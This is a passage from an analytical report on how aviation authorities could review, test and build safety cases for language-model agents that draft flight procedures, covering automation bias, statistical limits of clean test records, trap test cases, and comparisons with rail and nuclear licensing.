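A second person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid had failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions, but no less likely to miss events. Omissions are particularly worrying here because retrieval also tends to leave out exceptions.

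These experiments are only indirect evidence. The participants had to monitor several things at once, while a procedure reviewer has hours or days, professional training and a written standard. But FPDAM's wrong heights were published in a system that requires independent review. No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors designers catch in an agent's drafts. AutoFPDesigner's completion rate rose from 75% to 100% with human feedback, but that rate counts finished routes, not errors caught.

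Having reviewers calculate the important values before they see the agent's answers is better than asking them to be more careful, which is unlikely to be enough. For the 230 m hill, the reviewer would receive the route and the obstacle data, work out a climb gradient of 3.7%, and only then see that the agent had proposed 3.6%. The FAA's practice of rebuilding a procedure during review is close to this, provided the reviewer doesn't start from the draft's figures.

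The authority could also plant known errors among the drafts and record how many the reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to their X-ray displays. The planted errors would have to include omitted exceptions and misread distances as well as wrong sums. Someone would also have to remove every draft with a planted error before publication.

Thorough review would reduce the time an agent saves. An agent may draft a route in minutes, but a reviewer who recalculates every element needs about as long as before. If the provider expects reviewers to approve more designs each day because drafting is faster, the authority can no longer assume that they verify the agent's output in full.

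## How much evidence would be enough to trust an agent's designs?

To shorten its reviews, a provider must rely on the agent for something, so it needs to know how often the agent's designs are wrong. A long run of designs without a fault, the obvious evidence, supports a much weaker conclusion than most people would expect.

### What a clean record shows

Count a design as a failure if it breaks any criterion, and suppose the agent fails on a share p of its designs. The chance that n independent designs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

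p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent produces n test designs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n, as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. If the true rate were higher than this limit, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Designs tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
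|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |

AutoFPDesigner scored perfectly on the 15-degree rule, but probably on only eight designs, so its failure rate on that rule alone could still be 31%. Even if an agent redesigned the FAA's whole inventory of nearly 20,000 procedures without a mistake, the FAA couldn't rule out about three faulty designs in the next 20,000.

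A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so an authority would need roughly 4,700 designs instead of 3,000 to support a rate of 0.1%.

The formula also assumes that the test designs are independent and resemble future work. Thirty departures from one runway share most of their obstacles, so they provide less evidence than thirty from different airports. Tan adds that the result applies only to the configuration tested, so a new model needs a full new set of tests. Testing also misses any failure that nobody recognises. For example, until ICAO's bulletin in April 2026, reviewers who followed Doc 8168 would have passed LPV approaches whose corridor was too narrow.

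### Aviation's targets

Aviation authorities express their safety targets per flight or per flight hour, and these targets are far smaller than any number in the table. ICAO's obstacle surfaces for the instrument landing system are based on a target of one accident in 10 million approaches, or 1 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, according to CARC's *Control of Obstacles* (2018), guidance from Jordan's aviation regulator that draws on an ICAO manual. The same target is the benchmark for ICAO's collision risk model, a program that calculates the combined risk from all the obstacles around such an approach.

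Other parts of aviation measure risk in different units. For aircraft separation over the Bay of Bengal, the Arabian Sea and the Indian Ocean, the regional monitoring agency BOBASMA uses a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. That number is 20 times smaller than the target for approaches, but the standard isn't necessarily 20 times stricter, because it is measured per flight hour rather than per approach.

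Establishing a risk of 10⁻⁷ by counting safe approaches would take about 30 million without an accident, and nobody did it that way. The FAA's *ILS Obstacle Risk Analysis* (1986) reports that the collision risk model came from just over 2,000 approaches in bad weather, logged in four countries. Even with no accidents, a count of 2,000 approaches supports an upper limit of only 0.15% on the risk. The modellers could estimate smaller risks because the data showed how far aircraft strayed from the intended path. Small deviations are common, and their pattern can be used to estimate how rare large ones are.

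The same shortcut doesn't work for an agent's errors, because an agent that omits the 75 m minimum clearance after a turn doesn't first produce a series of designs in which it nearly omits it.

Even with this model, the FAA didn't let staff use the calculated risk as the only reason to accept an approach that broke the standard criteria. The criteria don't guarantee the target either. CARC explains that the surfaces are simple planes so that designers could apply them by hand, and that a dense group of obstacles below them adds to the total risk. It also describes the assumptions about how steeply aircraft climb after a missed approach, and how far they spread out, as arbitrary. Even perfect compliance with the criteria therefore wouldn't show that an agent's approaches meet the 10⁻⁷ target.

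### One bad design, many flights

A failure rate per design is a different quantity from an accident rate per flight. The extra risk from faulty designs is

share of flights on faulty procedures × accident risk that the fault adds to each of those flights

If one of a country's 1,000 equally busy procedures is faulty, and each flight on it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting an obstacle (an invented figure), the fault adds 1 × 10⁻⁸ to the country's average risk per flight. That is a tenth of the target for approaches, but the risk on the faulty procedure itself is 100 times the target.

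If 10,000 flights a year use that procedure and nobody notices the fault until the five-year review, the fault affects 50,000 flights. The chance of at least one accident is then about 39%. The national average can still be good even when the risk on that route is this high. A pilot's mistake usually endangers one flight, but a mistake in a procedure endangers every flight that uses it until someone corrects the chart.

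Many design errors are much less dangerous than this. With a 3.6% climb instead of 3.7%, an aircraft still passes 63 m above the 230 m hill. Testers should record the size of each shortfall as well as the number of failures, because ten designs each 1 m too low need a very different response from one that is 60 m too low.

### Why the argument has to rest on structure

Since tests of the agent alone can't get near these targets, most of the confidence has to come from the way the whole process is arranged. Suppose an agent produces 300 clean designs, and a checker separately catches 300 planted errors out of 300. Each result supports a failure rate below 1%. If the agent and the checker fail independently, at most about 0.01% of designs are faulty and get through. Showing that directly would take 30,000 clean designs. (Because the argument needs both limits to hold, the confidence drops from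 95% to about 90%.)

The 600 tests don't show whether the failures are independent. Evidence of independence has to come from facts about the process, such as who programmed the checker and which documents they worked from.

A checker also allows better evidence than sampling. Engineers can read its code, compare each constant with the standard, and prove that some of its rules hold for every distance and height. They can't do the same for a language model's response to a sentence in its prompt.

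*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks verifiable risk thresholds and contrasts it with DO-178, the standard for airborne software. The paper is right that DO-178 gives regulators something definite to check, but the standard demands a fully traceable development process, so the example supports structure more than statistics. One kind of structure is not enough, however. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which deals with certifying neural networks in aviation, cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each met only some of the objectives.

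### A safety case for one departure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose an agent has drawn a straight departure over the 230 m hill, with a 3.7% climb. The main claim is that aircraft able to make this climb, with all engines working, will stay safely clear of terrain and obstacles. It depends on several smaller claims:

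| Claim | Main evidence | Does it rest on the language model? |
|---|---|---|
| The request is right: runway, destination and types of aircraft | A designer's signed confirmation of the inputs | Yes, until a person confirms them |
| The obstacle and terrain data are accurate, current and unaltered | Survey records, stated accuracy, and a digital fingerprint of the file | No, if the agent can't edit the data |
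| The criteria are in force and adequate | The State's adopted edition, later directives, and a comparison with another standard | No |
| The route meets every criterion in the checker | The checker's validation report and its output for this design | No, if people wrote the checker from the original standard |
| The route meets the remaining criteria | A second designer's decisions, with reasons | Partly, if the designer relies on the agent's explanation |
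| The altitudes and gradients are right | A calculation by someone who hasn't seen the agent's figures | No |
| Aircraft can fly the route | Validation in a simulator or an aircraft | No |
| The chart and the aircraft databases match the approved design | A comparison of the published data with the approved file | No |
| The procedure stays safe | Obstacle monitoring, pilots' reports and periodic reviews | No |

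These claims depend on each other. An aircraft climbing at 3.7% passes over the hill at 301 m, which is 7 m above the 294 m the criteria require. The checker's pass is sound only if the hill's surveyed height is right to within that 7 m. A new 15 m mast on the summit would make the departure non-compliant, however good the original evidence was, so somebody has to watch for new masts.

A person has to judge the claim about the remaining criteria, such as how much clearance to add for mountain winds. A designer who adds none has to explain why, and a reviewer has to be able to disagree.

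A safety case also needs a rule for missing evidence. In Tan's example, a model wrote the program that generated the geometry for a structural analysis of part of a wing spar. The geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation grid would give the same values, so the stress criteria went to an engineer rather than being passed. The study covers one component, its author ran it, and it claims neither certification nor structural safety, but the rule is still worth copying. Under it, the 7 m margin shouldn't count as a pass if the survey of the hill has no date.

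In this safety case, the agent mostly affects how good the route is, and safety depends on it in only two places. Safety can come to depend on language models in more places without anyone noticing. Several of the table's "no" entries become "yes" if a model translates the standard into the checker's code, or if a second designer asks a model to draft the reasons for a decision. The provider should update the table whenever it gives a model a new task.

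### A test programme for the agent

The authority still needs to test the agent, because the share of bad drafts affects how many get past the checker and because human reviewers need to know which mistakes to expect. No authority appears to have published a programme for such tests, but the gaps in earlier experiments suggest what one should include.

The first part is blind redesign. The testers give the agent the request and data behind a published procedure but remove the procedure itself from the agent's document store. They then score the new route against the criteria, not by its resemblance to the published one. Published charts may also be in the model's training data, so some tests should use invented airports or altered terrain.

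The FAA's periodic reviews would supply plenty of test cases. By MITRE's figures, FAA staff would complete 3,000 reviews in three to six months, and an agent could redesign each procedure as it came up for review. Checking 3,000 redesigns by hand at half a day each would take 1,500 working days, so it would be more practical to run the checker on all of them and have designers recalculate a random sample in full.

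The testers should mix in first drafts by human designers and hide which drafts came from the agent. That would supply the missing error rate for human drafts.

The second part consists of traps, in which a particular clause or fact changes the answer. Each of these examples assumes that the airspace leaves no room to avoid the obstacle:

| Test case | Correct result | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
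| 230 m hill at 8 km, straight departure | 3.7% climb | 3.6%, from rounding to the nearest tenth |
| The same hill after a 14° turn | 3.7% | 3.8%, from applying the 75 m minimum too early |
| The same hill after a 16° turn | 3.8% | 3.7%, from missing the 75 m minimum |
| The same hill, 2 km to one side of a straight track | 3.7% | 3.6%, from measuring the direct distance |
| 30 m mast, 500 m from the runway end | Standard climb, with the mast shown on the chart | A published climb of 5.8% |
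| Helicopter departure, with both of ICAO's conflicting gradients supplied | A question to the designer | 4.2%, without comment |
| A request that no compliant route can satisfy | A refusal, with the reason | A route that breaks a rule |

The pair with turns of 14° and 16° is especially useful because an agent that always adds the larger clearance would pass the 16° case by luck and fail the 14° case. To support a 1% limit on the failure rate for each trap, the agent would need to pass about 300 varied versions of it without a failure, so 40 traps would require about 12,000 designs. Software can do most of the scoring because the testers know the answers in advance.

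Repeated runs are necessary too, but they can't replace new cases. If testers run ten cases 300 times each without a failure, the 3,000 designs are good evidence about those ten cases. For estimating the failure rate on new cases, the sample size is still ten, and the 95% upper confidence limit is 26%.

The most direct way to test whether the text constrains the agent is to change the text. In a test copy of the standard, the testers could raise the minimum clearance after a turn from 75 m to 95 m. The climb over the hill would then have to be 4.0%. An agent that answers 3.8% has used the old figure, either from its training or from existing procedures. A harder version would keep the old edition in the document store beside the new one, with only the effective dates to show which applies. Failure on either version would be evidence against the claim by Zhu and colleagues that a model can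 work directly from a standard's text.

Testers should also hold back whole airports, including some in mountains and on coasts, and report the results for each type of terrain separately. If 2,700 of 3,000 clean designs are for airports on plains and 300 are for airports in mountains, the limit is 0.1% overall but 1% for mountain airports. An authority could approve the agent for plains and wait for more evidence about mountains.

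After any change to the model, prompt or document store, the provider should run a fixed set of regression tests to check that what used to work still does. If the new version fails in 1% of cases, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, but if it fails in 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. If no test fails, the provider therefore has reason to continue testing the new version, but can't count the old version's record as evidence for it.

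Finally, the authority should set the pass mark before testing begins and keep some cases secret. If developers adjust the prompt after a failure, the agent's later success on the same case is weak evidence, because they may have fixed only that case.

### Arguments from aviation, rail and nuclear power

Nobody appears to have published a complete safety case for a language model that produces safety-critical designs in aviation or nuclear power. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a general framework, describes language models' tendency to give plausible but false answers as an open challenge for safety-critical use. The published arguments mostly deal with the problem by not basing safety claims on the model's output.

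*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) takes this approach with a tool that writes possible accident scenarios from aviation incident reports. The scenarios receive no credit towards certification. Qualified analysts review and classify them, and decide which to keep. This protects well against false scenarios, which take up some of an analyst's time, but less well against missing ones, because people who check automated work tend to overlook omissions.

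Ghazanfari and colleagues reach a similar position after their air traffic control tests. They recommend keeping current models outside the control loop, where the models could still draft routine transmissions or help run training simulators.

A railway study comes closest to the structure proposed here for flight procedures. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), by the software company CLEARSY, describes work for the International Union of Railways in which an image-recognition model proposes that a track is clear. An independent controller then tests the proposed path against rules on gauge, curvature and whether the rails are parallel. CLEARSY argues that safety relies only on the controller, so nobody has to justify the model's inner workings.

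That argument holds only if the controller detects every dangerous proposal, which is hard when it relies on the model to detect what is on the track. The model could draw two parallel rails correctly and still miss an object lying between them. Flight procedure design is an easier case because the hill's position and height come from a survey, which the checker can read without going through the agent.

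*AI in Railway Software*, a white paper from the vendor Critical Software, says that EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, also strictly limits the use of AI in safety-critical development. The white paper proposes using generative AI for tasks such as tracing requirements and making reviews more consistent.

The sharpest dispute is in nuclear power. Westinghouse has built a language model to support licensing, Lloyd's Register is working with Microsoft on licences for nuclear-powered ships, and Atomic Canyon has partnerships with two US national laboratories. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that such projects misunderstand the purpose of licensing documents, which is to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. In one Microsoft example, a user asks a model to describe a diagram from a plant's licence application.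 Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody who needed that explanation would be qualified to work on the application. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* draws on their work to call for a federal ban.

Some of their evidence on accuracy is weak. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model scored below 50% on isolated factual questions. Both models are now old, and answering such questions is a different task from drafting with a plant's records at hand. But their main objection would apply even if the drafts were accurate. An engineer who signs a correct document without understanding it won't know what to do when one of its assumptions fails.

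Nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have published joint principles for using AI, which ask for assurance in proportion to the system's autonomy and the consequences of failure. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) builds on these principles and proposes software that reopens the affected parts of a safety case when an assumption fails. If the safety case for each LPV approach had listed the assumption that receivers keep to the tighter tolerance, an authority could have used such software to find every affected procedure on the day of ICAO's bulletin.

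Software that maintains a safety case can also make the case harder for people to follow. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that automation can produce assurance documents that look coherent while the people who sign them understand less and less. Bloomfield proposes that each person involved in a decision write a statement of what they understand, which others can then challenge.

For the departure over the hill, the designer would explain, without using the agent's text, why the climb is 3.7%, how they measured the distance, and how tall a mast on the summit would have to be to change the answer. Bloomfield describes the method as work in progress and gives no results. An authority could test it by planting the same errors in two sets of drafts, asking only one group of reviewers for such explanations, and counting how many errors each group finds.
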